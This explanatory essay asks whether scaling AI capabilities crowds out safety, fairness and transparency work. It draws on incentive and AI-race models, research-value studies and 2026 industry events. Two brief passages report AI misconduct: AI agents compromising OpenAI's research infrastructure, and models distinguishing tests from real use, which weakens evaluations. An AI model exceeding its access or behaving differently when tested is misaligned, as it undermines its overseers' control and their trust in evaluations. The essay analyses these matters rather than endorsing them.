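# Does Scaling AI Capabilities Crowd Out Safety, Fairness and Transparency Work, and Which Institutions Counter This?

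## What would it mean for scaling to crowd out other work?

Scaling means improving AI models by making them larger, training them on more data, and using more computing power to build and run them. Since about 2020 it has been the main strategy of frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic whose models are among the most capable. Critics argue that scaling draws money, staff and attention away from making those models safe, secure, fair and open to outside inspection. Defenders reply that scaling pays for that work and produces better tools for it. The two sides often argue about different things, partly because people use "crowding out" in at least three senses.

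### How scaling became the main strategy

Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2024), in *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*, trace the idea to AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. Graduate students trained it on graphics chips, originally developed for video games, and it beat models that had needed tens of thousands of ordinary processors. Its designers wrote that they could improve their results simply by waiting for faster chips and bigger datasets. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton turned this into a general rule that approaches using more computation win in the long run.

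*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reported that a language model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, falls along a smooth power law as developers add parameters, data or computing power ("compute"). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the relationship between loss and compute as L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α), where C is compute, L∞ is a floor that loss can't fall below however much compute is added, A is a constant, and α determines how quickly loss approaches the floor. α tends to be small. If it were 0.05, for example, ten times the compute would remove about 11 percent of the error above the floor, and halving that error would take about a million times the compute.

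The return on added compute is poor but predictable, so a company can plan around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with more than 100 contributing experts, puts the growth in training compute at about fivefold a year. It also warns that scaling laws are observed regularities that may break down, and that they predict technical scores rather than value to users. Scaling no longer means only bigger training runs, because developers now get much of their improvement from further training after the first run and from letting a model compute for longer before it answers.

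### The work that might lose out

Safety work is research, testing and engineering meant to prevent accidents, misuse and behaviour that a system's developers did not intend. In 2025, for example, several companies tested whether new models could help novices develop biological weapons. The companies could not rule this out, so they released the models with additional safeguards, as Bengio and colleagues report.

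Security work protects models, their weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and the computers they run on from theft, tampering and unauthorised access. It also keeps systems contained while developers test them. One example is a bug bounty, in which a developer rewards outsiders for reporting security flaws in its systems.

Fairness work finds, explains and reduces unjustified differences in how AI systems treat groups of people. The best-known example is *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found gender and racial bias in commercial face-analysis products. In *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, Thais (2024) considers the study essential in pushing the companies to improve those products, and points out that outsiders conducted it.

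Transparency means telling outsiders how a model was built, tested and used. Developers usually do this in a system card, a document they publish with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards.

These categories overlap. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) counts training a model on human preferences as safety research, but the same training also makes the model a better product, so anyone adding up safety spending has to decide whether to include it. Counts of papers also depend on the definition of safety research, since a broader one would include more work. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) deliberately uses a narrow definition, built around misalignment, misuse and catastrophic risk, and puts general work on reliability in a separate class.

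The worry came from two groups: the AI ethics community, which studies the harm that AI systems do to people now, and people who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. Critics of large models in the first group include Gebru, who lost her job at Google over a 2021 paper on the risks of language models, and Varoquaux and colleagues, who grant that scale is sometimes useful but see "too much focus on scale and not enough value on other research". In the second group, Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, told Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that he does not believe AI can be safely scaled. The two groups often have different losses in mind. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes the first as treating the problem as a matter of justice and the second as a matter of control. Thais counts funding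 for research on catastrophic risk as part of the problem, because groups working on present harms get so little by comparison. Attention to one group's concerns can also displace the other's, as when the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of capability and dropped bias, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered.

### Three claims under one name

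The strongest claim is that safety, fairness and transparency work shrinks in absolute terms, with fewer people, less money or less published information than before. A weaker claim is that the work grows but its share falls because the rest of the field grows faster. A third is that the work grows more slowly than the risks it is meant to address.

A hypothetical budget shows how these can differ. Suppose a developer spends $100 million in its first year, including $10 million on safety, security, fairness and transparency combined. Doing that work properly would have cost $20 million. Two years later, the company is ten times the size, its models can do far more, and doing the work properly would cost $160 million.

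| | Year 1 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole budget | $100m | $1,000m |
| Spent on the four kinds of work | $10m | $50m |
| Share of the budget | 10% | 5% |
| Cost of doing the work properly | $20m | $160m |
| Portion of the need covered | 50% | 31% |

Spending has risen fivefold in absolute terms, and the company could truthfully boast about that. But the share has halved, and the company now covers less than a third of the need, down from half.

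The share and the shortfall also don't have to change together. If doing the work properly cost only $60 million in the third year, the share would still have halved while coverage rose to 83 percent. If the company had instead held the share at 10 percent and spent $100 million, but the need had grown to $400 million, coverage would have dropped to 25 percent.

Something like the first half of this happens in real data. Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences. Papers on AI ethics, which include work on fairness, privacy and accountability, rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025. Their share of all papers stayed between 5 and 7 percent because the conferences were growing too. Safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282 over the same period, or from 0.5 to 6.4 percent of all papers. So neither field shrank or lost share overall at these conferences between 2020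 and 2025. We can't tell from a count of papers whether either grew fast enough.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, is more useful for understanding the shortfall. It models a company that gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. The company's total compute doubles every six months, so a constant 5 percent becomes eight times as much safety compute over the 18-month scenario. Even so, the scenario carries a 75 percent chance that humans lose control of AI. That figure isn't evidence about the real danger, because it is an input taken from a worked example by Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, and Gan also runs the model at 25 percent. The model does show that giving safety research a constant share of compute doesn't rule out a shortfall, even when total compute grows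 fast.

It also shows why spending is an unreliable measure of results. In Gan's baseline, half of what the company learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. Doubling that share from 5 to 10 percent therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth, though the real effect is unknown.

The shortfall claim is hard to assess because there is no agreed unit for measuring the need, which can grow even when the list of tests stays the same. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so developers learn less from a given test than they used to. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) makes the more basic objection that safety is a property of a whole system, including its operators and the organisation around it. If he is right, a developer could run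 every model test on its list and still leave much of the need unmet.

Comparing budgets is a poor way to judge whether scaling crowds out transparency, since a disclosure costs little to write. It makes more sense to compare what a developer knows with what it discloses. A company might publish a system card for every public release while running stronger models internally that outsiders know almost nothing about. The number of system cards would hold steady even as that gap widened.

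### Whether scaling is to blame

Even if the records show a falling share or a shortfall, scaling may not have caused it. The causal claim is that developers would have done more of the other work, or at least kept up better with the risks, if they had put less into scaling and nothing else about their situation had changed.

Scaling can crowd out other work most directly by competing with it for chips. In its stock-market filing, as quoted by Gan, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and says that demand has historically exceeded capacity. A safety experiment therefore competes with training runs and paying customers for the same machines. But scarcity alone doesn't determine which of these gets less compute; someone has to choose. In Gan's model, safety's share can rise from 5 to 14.8 percent without delaying new capabilities if the whole increase is taken from compute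 that serves customers.

Scaling can also crowd out other work less directly, through incentives. Economists describe this with a "multitask" model, in which effort shifts towards whatever is measured and rewarded. Thais argues more simply that money and people are limited, so prioritising some research questions lowers the priority of others. This is surely true at any given moment, but it is less compelling over several years because the pool of money and people grows. The ten conferences in Silva's count accepted 6,946 papers in 2020 and 20,160 in 2025.

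Against scaling stand at least five rival explanations:

- **Competition.** A developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful one, whatever the two are competing over. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads that company's filing as saying it will slow down only if the whole industry does.
- **Investor pressure.** OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing in September 2026 to sell shares to the public, and Mills reports that they face pressure to justify their valuations with ever better models.
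- **Politics.** Dobbe describes executive orders in early 2025 that attacked US regulatory structures which might have supported safety norms. Silva notes political attacks on research associated with diversity, equity and inclusion, which would fall on fairness work in particular.
- **Litigation.** A company that has trained on copyrighted text without a licence has an obvious reason to keep quiet about its data if it expects to be sued.
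- **Deliberate secrecy.** Developers also withhold information to protect trade secrets or to make a model harder to attack. In the second case, security work is what reduces transparency.

Scaling can itself bring about some of these other causes. It is expensive, as Forlini (2026) illustrates in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. A developer spending that much needs outside investors, while one content with small models might not. If those investors then press for cuts to the safety budget, the cuts should still count as an effect of scaling. Politics is a separate cause, because a change of government can hurt fairness research even at a company that has never trained a large model.

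The explanations predict different patterns, so evidence could help tell them apart. A shortage of chips should first reduce experiments that need a lot of compute and spare work that needs little. If a developer stops publishing a system card, which takes hardly any compute, the shortage is a poor explanation. Fear of lawsuits should make companies disclose less about their training data without affecting what they publish about test results. Political pressure should reduce fairness work more than security work, and have a larger effect in the United States than elsewhere, with a shift around a change of government. Competition should reduce work that takes time before a release, and the effect should ease when a developer has a comfortable lead.

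Comparing companies would also help. If developers of modest models disclose as little as frontier developers facing the same courts and rivals, scale is probably not the reason they disclose so little. But the companies that spend the most on compute also tend to have the most investors, the strongest rivals and the most to lose in court, so anyone who simply compares large companies with small ones will attribute the effects of all these factors to scaling.

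Records from inside the companies would avoid some of this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three things to measure for the public, including how compute is allocated. Safety work took an estimated 6 percent of the company's research and development compute in the week of July 13–20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. One week's figure can't show a trend. Publishing the figure every quarter, along with the compute requests from safety teams that managers refused, would begin to show whether safety work is limited by a shortage of chips or a lack of interest.

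## Why would a strategy centred on scale neglect other goals?

A developer with no rivals could still neglect safety, fairness and transparency because of how it rewards its own staff. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explain the economics of this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. One of their examples is a dispute over whether schools should pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to concentrate on the basic skills tested at the expense of curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing.

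Both sides could be right, because rewarding one duty affects how people divide their attention as well as how hard they work. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that when an employer can't measure an important duty, a fixed wage can work better than a bonus for the duty it can measure, even if that measurement is perfectly accurate.

AI developers face something similar. They can measure capabilities with benchmarks (standard sets of scored tasks) and sales figures. Safety is harder to measure because success often means an accident didn't happen.

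### A model of divided effort

A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, shows what the outcome depends on. Suppose a research team puts effort x into capabilities and effort y into safety. It earns a for each unit of capabilities effort and b for each unit of safety effort, so its total reward is ax + by. The reward can include professional pride as well as pay, so b needn't be zero just because nobody measures safety. The effort costs the team

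½(x² + y²) + gxy

The squared terms make each extra unit of effort costlier than the last. The final term describes how effort on one task affects the cost of the other. If g is positive, capabilities work raises the cost of safety work, and economists call the two substitutes. If g is negative, capabilities work lowers the cost of safety work, and the two are complements.

The team adds effort to each task until the last unit costs as much as it earns, which happens when a = x + gy and b = y + gx. Solving these equations gives

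y = (b − ga) / (1 − g²)

as long as g lies between −1 and 1 and neither effort falls to zero. Now hold the reward for safety at b = 1 and raise the reward for capabilities from a = 1 to a = 1.5.

| g | Safety effort when a = 1 | Safety effort when a = 1.5 | Safety's share of all effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (substitutes) | 0.67 | 0.33 | falls from 50% to 20% |
| 0 (no interaction) | 1.00 | 1.00 | falls from 50% to 40% |
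| −0.5 (complements) | 2.00 | 2.33 | falls from 50% to 47% |

With g = 0.5, safety effort halves even though the reward for it has not fallen. If a rose to 2, safety effort would stop. With g = −0.5, the same rise in a increases safety effort, but capabilities effort grows faster.

The dispute over scaling is about the sign of g. Critics think capabilities work makes the other work harder, and defenders think it makes the other work easier. We can't settle this by looking at safety's share of effort, because in this model that share falls whenever a rises, whatever the value of g. Only the absolute amount of safety effort distinguishes the cases.

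The sign of g may also differ between kinds of work. Varoquaux and colleagues argue that developers of larger models use larger datasets, which are harder to document and audit. This suggests a positive g for transparency and fairness. They point to LAION, a family of datasets with up to billions of image-text pairs, in which the larger versions contained disproportionately more problematic material than the smaller ones. On safety, Dobbe similarly argues that large models are so inscrutable that engineers struggle to control their flexibility. A model that helped researchers find flaws in other models would lower g.

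The sign of g also affects how a manager who cares about safety should set rewards. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by weakening the rewards for competing tasks. If nobody can measure safety, only the second option is left, so a manager who thought g was positive would weaken the rewards for capabilities. A manager who cared just as much about safety but thought g was negative would have good reason to strengthen them.

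### Sharing chips and staff

In most of their analysis, Holmstrom and Milgrom treat attention as a single input that a worker can divide among tasks. The more attention one task takes, the harder it is to give more to any other. Chips fit this description well. When a company has a fixed number of them, using more for capabilities experiments leaves fewer for safety experiments.

A strategy centred on scale need not neglect other goals if the company can easily buy more chips. With an unlimited supply at a steady price, a larger training run wouldn't make a safety experiment more expensive, and g would be zero as far as hardware was concerned. Anthropic's history of compute shortages suggests that it has not had such a supply.

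People are less interchangeable than chips, and a company can protect their time by splitting up the jobs. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer should give easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another, and offer strong performance pay only to the first. A separate safety team fits this logic, because its members don't lose a bonus when they ignore a benchmark.

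The arrangement has two weaknesses. First, the safety team still needs chips from the common pool, and the managers who allocate them may themselves be accountable for capabilities. A reserved quota, such as the one OpenAI promised to a safety team in 2023, would deal with this if managers honoured it. Second, the arrangement assumes that someone can separate the tasks. That seems realistic for testing a finished model, but less so for work that changes how developers train the model.

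The model gives a reason to expect scaling and safety work to compete for chips and staff, but it can't show how much safety work any actual company has lost as a result.

### What benchmarks and citations reward

In academic research, reviewers, prize juries and hiring committees set the rewards, rather than a single employer, and they rely heavily on benchmarks. Varoquaux and colleagues describe a field in which a handful of benchmarks define the state of the art and beating them helps researchers win awards, tenure and funding. Larger models have usually scored higher, so researchers turn to scale, and reviewers come to expect it.

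One review they cite concerned a paper about models whose confidence is accurate on average but not within some subsets of the data. This is close to a fairness problem, because a subset may correspond to a group of people. The reviewer wondered whether more data and a larger model would make the problem vanish, and asked for a demonstration, which many university labs couldn't afford.

In *Green AI* (2019), Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues tried to measure how strongly the field favoured accuracy over efficiency. They sampled 60 papers from three leading conferences and noted each paper's claimed main contribution. Accuracy was the target of 90 percent of the papers from ACL, a language conference, 80 percent from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and 75 percent from CVPR, a computer-vision conference. Only 10 percent of the ACL papers and 20 percent of the CVPR papers claimed a gain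 in efficiency.

Schwartz and colleagues use the name "Red AI" for research that buys accuracy with massive computing power. They write the cost of a result R as

Cost(R) ∝ E × D × H

where E is the cost of processing one example, D is the size of the training dataset and H is the number of experiments that researchers run to tune the model. Doubling all three makes the result eight times as expensive, and a leaderboard that lists only accuracy hides this. They proposed that papers report the number of floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps, behind each result, so that efficiency could count alongside accuracy. Efficiency is much easier to measure than safety or fairness. If researchers neglected even efficiency because leaderboards left it out, the outlook for goals that nobody can easily score is worse.

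Money adds to the pressure. Thais borrows the term "novelty trap" to describe how researchers respond to funders who expect quick returns by exaggerating the novelty of their work and playing down concerns about safety and reliability. The Chinese technology company Baidu went further and cheated on ImageNet, a popular image-recognition benchmark, to support its marketing claims.

The most detailed evidence about what the field values comes from Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*. They took the 100 most-cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Six researchers read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, and labelled more than 3,500 sentences with the values each presented as desirable. They began with seven ethical principles and user rights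 and added other values as they found them. They also recorded whether each paper connected its work to a social need and whether it discussed possible harm.

| What the paper does | Share of the 100 papers |
|---|---|
| Values performance | 96% |
| Values generalisation to other data or tasks | 89% |
| Values building on past work | 88% |
| Values quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Values efficiency | 84% |
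| Values novelty | 77% |
| Mentions a need in society | 32% |
| Makes a rigorous case that the work serves such a need | 4% |
| Mentions possible harm | 2% |

No paper mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Even efficiency mostly served growth. Of the papers that presented efficiency as valuable, only 15 percent referred to needing few resources. The others referred to qualities like speed, which lets researchers train larger models or use more data.

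The labels involve judgement. Pairs of annotators double-checked 40 percent of the papers and agreed 87 percent of the time on which values a sentence expressed, but their agreement score after correcting for chance was only moderate, at 0.45. They agreed more closely on whether a paper discussed harm. The sample also leaves out specialist venues, such as the conference on fairness, accountability and transparency where Birhane and colleagues published this study. The study is good evidence of what the field's most admired papers emphasised, but weaker evidence of how much fairness work existed.

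Scaling didn't start the neglect of possible harm, though it may have prolonged it. Only two papers in the whole sample mentioned possible harm, so at most two of those from 2008 and 2009 did. Those papers came out before AlexNet, and more than a decade before scaling became the main strategy.

Jiang, August and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, extended the approach to 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. They used word lists to detect ten values, including one for fairness, bias, privacy and ethics. Computer-vision abstracts stood out for mentioning performance, generalisability and novelty, as Birhane and colleagues would have expected. But across AI fields as a whole, abstracts mentioned seven of the ten values increasingly often over the decade. Jiang and colleagues think researchers had learned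 to state their values more clearly. Researchers could have done that without changing what they worked on.

Researchers could also have an incentive to pursue scale if papers that used more computing power were cited more. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, tested this on 13,921 papers from three language conferences. Among papers from 2020 to 2023 with usable hardware details, the fifth with the most powerful hardware had 84 to 90 percent of the reported computing capability in a given year, but only 27 to 32 percent of the citations. Papers with ten times the capability ranked about 3.5 percentage points higher in citations.

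So an academic who only wants citations has little reason to seek more chips. But that last estimate compares papers on the same topic from the same year, so it can't show whether a researcher would gain citations by leaving fairness for a more fashionable topic such as AI agents, which is the choice that matters for crowding out.

### Universities that depend on companies

Few universities can build frontier models. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, report that industry produced nearly 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024, while the research group Epoch AI identified none from academia. They also cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four graphics chips at a time and 85 percent of respondents had no cloud computing budget.

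Academics still write most papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that people adapt to many tasks. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that such papers grew from 2 percent of those accepted at eight conferences in 2022 to 35 percent in 2024. Academics led 4,851 of the papers in the collection and industry researchers led 1,425. But the academics mostly worked on models that companies had made. Meta's Llama, whose weights anyone can download, was the most common, followed by OpenAI's GPT models. Only 13 percent of the papers concerned pre-training, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge general dataset.

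This limits the questions that outsiders can answer. University researchers can test whether a finished model treats two groups of people differently. To find out which pre-training choice caused the difference, they would need to train several versions or persuade a company to do so. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) warns that groups without industrial-scale compute may be unable to reproduce or challenge companies' claims about frontier systems. Poorer institutions are even more limited. According to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), their researchers often rely on older models or restricted free versions.

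A shortage of chips doesn't explain why academics would neglect fairness or safety altogether. Hao and colleagues found that accepted papers used a median of four graphics chips, and much fairness testing requires only access to a product, as *Gender Shades* demonstrated. If anything, a researcher with four chips has a reason to look for problems that larger laboratories have ignored rather than compete with them on scale.

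Dependence on companies might still discourage criticism. In Birhane and colleagues' sample, the share of papers with at least one author from a company rose from 24 percent in 2008–09 to 55 percent in 2018–19. Including company funding, 79 percent of the later papers had a corporate tie. Varoquaux and colleagues argue that reliance on corporate resources makes academics less likely to challenge the companies' approach. This is plausible, but neither study shows that researchers changed their questions to please a company. Birhane and colleagues' sample couldn't reveal a decline in attention to harm, because almost none of the earlier papers discussed it.

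Public money can narrow research too. Allen and Taufer point out that universities treat grants as a sign of excellence when they promote staff, so a professor may reasonably study what is fundable rather than what seems most important. They base this partly on their own experience and call for surveys to test it.

### The case for concentrating on what works

Varoquaux and colleagues combine many of these mechanisms into a broader argument. They reject the assumptions that scale is what drives improvement and that every interesting problem in AI needs a large model. In one study of epilepsy patients, for example, simple logistic regression predicted surgical outcomes as well as deep learning did. On the tables of data that businesses commonly use, decision-tree methods predicted better than neural networks and ran much faster.

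They think the field overlooks such results because the preference for scale reinforces itself. Large models win on benchmarks, which brings in money for still larger models, and the companies that can afford them then have a reason to defend the approach. The expense also pushes companies to find revenue, which can conflict with more cautious development. Meanwhile, researchers give too little attention to questions they could study on small models, including how to measure a model's uncertainty and how to interpret what it has learned, both of which matter for safety.

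The obvious reply is that a field may rightly concentrate on what works. Researchers in the early 2010s couldn't have known which approach would succeed, and once one did, it was sensible to move people and money towards it. Sutton's "bitter lesson" is a strong version of this view. Even critics such as Schwartz and colleagues partly agree. They called Red AI valuable and accepted that spending on larger models still improved results, though at a falling rate. The reply has become more persuasive since then. Varoquaux and colleagues argued that the benefits of scale tend to level off, but their evidence came from benchmarks and models that newer systems have far surpassed.

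This argument is a convincing defence of putting a lot into capabilities, but a much less convincing defence of putting little into everything else, because "what works" here means what raises a benchmark score or sells a product. In the model above, it justifies a high a but not a low b. The success of scaling strengthens the case for raising b, since a flaw in a model that millions of people use does more damage than a flaw in a laboratory prototype.

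Smaller models would not fix the problem by themselves. In *A Frugal AI Framework for India*, Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues (2026) recommend choosing the smallest model sufficient for a task, partly because narrow systems are often easier to interpret and govern, but they also acknowledge that an efficient system can still be unjust. A hospital that replaced a giant model with logistic regression would use much less computing power, but someone would still have to check whether the simpler model's predictions were worse for some patients than for others.

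## How does competition between developers change the incentives?

A developer that spends six more months on testing loses six months of sales. If it has rivals, it may also lose its customers to them, or lose its chance to influence how the technology develops. Competition can therefore lead even a developer that values safety to do less safety work than it would like.

### A model of an AI race

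*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability, c, between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of precautions, s, between 0 (none) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the losing teams, where e is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The losing teams therefore don't care who wins when e is 0, and find a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1. The parameter µ sets how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. When µ is large, a team gains little by skipping them.

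Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The teams are then all in the same position and choose the same s. If one of them lowers its precautions by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing, so it gains εse/µ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/n. No team wants to change its precautions when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

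s = µ / (en)

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than that. With two teams and both e and µ equal to 1, s is 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, s falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these risks when µ is 1:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
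|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Reducing enmity between teams always lowers the risk, but adding teams usually raises it. Surprisingly, knowledge of capabilities also makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble by cutting precautions. If everyone's capability is public, a leader with a close rival has a reason to do the same, and it can be careful without risking its lead only when that lead is large. However, adding teams can reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to beat a large field.

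### When better safety technology makes a race more dangerous

In this model, a winner that takes no precautions always causes a disaster. Suppose safety researchers reduce that chance to k. Armstrong and colleagues don't analyse this case, but it takes only a small change to their equations. For teams that know nobody's capability, the winner's chance of success becomes kµ/(en) until precautions reach zero. After that, the risk of disaster is simply k. With two teams and both e and µ equal to 1, the results are:

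| Chance of disaster without precautions (k) | Precautions each team chooses | Actual risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 50% |
| 80% | 0.25 | 60% |
| 67% | 0 | 67% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 20% | 0 | 20% |

A modest improvement in safety technology therefore raises the risk. Each precaution now prevents less harm but slows the teams just as much, so they drop more precautions. Once they have dropped them all, further improvements reduce the risk, but k has to fall below 50 percent before the race is safer than it was at the start. Real developers may not respond this strongly, but the example is a reason to doubt that a safety discovery makes everyone safer if competitors can use it to go faster.

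### A problem of collective action

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes a problem that can arise even among companies that would all prefer to be careful. Each would accept a slower pace if the others did too, but a company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors. The paper argues that existing incentives to develop AI responsibly may already be too weak, and that competition may weaken them further.

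"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" identifies five things that make companies more likely to cooperate: confidence that others will cooperate, a larger benefit when everyone does, a smaller loss for a company that cooperates alone, a smaller gain for one that doesn't cooperate when others do, and a worse outcome for all if nobody cooperates. An agreement to delay releases, for example, would be easier to keep if a company that broke it gained only a few weeks' sales.

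Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum reviewed the research on such problems, and de Neufville's summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* lists three types of solution: government regulation, private markets and self-organisation by the people involved. The case for relying on markets is that customers and courts already punish careless companies. The developers' 2026 proposals to slow down together are mostly attempts at self-organisation, though they also include requests for laws.

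### How well the model fits AI companies

The race in the model ends when one team wins. In reality, several companies sell competing AI systems, and releasing one three months after a rival doesn't put a company out of business. Companies therefore have less reason to take risks than the teams in the model do. But a careful leader isn't enough to prevent an accident, because any of its rivals could cause one.

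A race with one winner becomes more realistic if AI speeds up AI research, since the leader could use its best model to extend its lead. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), AI agents in the company's research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every human workday by mid-August 2026, up from less than one before June. OpenAI cautioned that its overall progress would probably not speed up as much, partly because research also needs compute.

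The assumption that precautions slow development was partly true at OpenAI that summer. On July 20, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It restored the service with tighter restrictions, and reinforcement learning, in which models learn from scored attempts at tasks, fell sharply. On August 7, OpenAI placed further restrictions on its Astra model because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, but the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the fall. These figures imply that the total fell by about 2 percent. The second set of restrictions slowed work on one model without much reducing the company's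 training and experiments overall.

### Whether courts and customers reward safety

Mills reports that President Trump and others who expect AI to be safe point to the civil or criminal liability companies face if their products aren't. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer similarly argues in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that being technically ahead will matter little if people and governments don't trust AI enough to adopt it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has long hoped for a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety.

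The race model supports the argument about liability, provided the penalty is large enough. Suppose the team that causes a disaster suffers an extra loss beyond the one everyone suffers. With two teams, no knowledge of capabilities, and e and µ equal to 1, an extra loss of 0.5 reduces the risk from 50 to 17 percent, and a loss of 1 eliminates it. With five teams, the same penalties reduce the risk from 80 percent to 47 and 30 percent, respectively.

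Real penalties, however, are limited by what a company can pay. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage, a court could recover only about a tenth of it, and the shareholders would lose no more than their shares. A company also can't compensate anyone after a catastrophe that destroys the courts.

Customers can penalize a developer only for failures they notice. A shop will replace a chatbot that insults shoppers, but it cannot easily tell whether the developer skipped testing if the model would help someone make biological weapons. Markets and courts are therefore likely to reduce frequent, visible failures much more than rare or hidden ones.

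### Investors and national rivalry

Mills cites a Goldman Sachs projection that more than $7 trillion will go into scaling AI over five years. Frontier developers will need to profit from that investment, which in her account means outpacing competitors. They also have to keep customers from switching to open-weight models, which anyone can download and which can be cheaper to run.

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's market value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day but had fallen closer to $1 trillion by November 28. A fall that large gives managers a reason to want a more impressive model soon.

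There is little direct evidence yet of how the listing has affected safety. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. It now has more than 5,000 employees, but much of that growth came before the listing, so public shareholders can't be the only cause. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company was still committed to putting safety at the centre. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

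National rivalry resembles the enmity in the race model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that if companies like his don't build powerful AI, humanity will lose the benefits of AI or authoritarian powers will control it. Trump wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" in a post, quoted by Mills, in which he repeated that he wouldn't slow AI down.

If American developers regard a Chinese victory as nearly as bad as a disaster, e stays close to 1 in their race with China, even if they trust one another completely. A large lead over China would still let them take more precautions, as a large lead does in the model when every team's capability is public. But they would have to protect that lead from theft, so security work matters for any plan to slow down.

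### Proposals to slow down together

In September 2026, the leading developers began to argue publicly for joint restraint. Lehane called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, and said OpenAI would work on voluntary standards with other companies without waiting for governments. A few days later, Amodei argued that developers must slow the improvement of capabilities so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". His argument implies that safety work is growing more slowly than the need for it.

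Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to Amodei's essay. Karpf agrees with Amodei about the dangers of a commercial race but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning that race while Amodei, its chief executive, called for a slower one. A leader has a selfish reason to favour a pause, because a pause would preserve its lead, but that doesn't make the pause a bad idea.

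*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with principles for legislation and a list of voluntary steps. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the principles as risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with access similar to employees', a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems autonomously building more powerful successors), and pacing the frontier more generally. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to its own risk assessors'.

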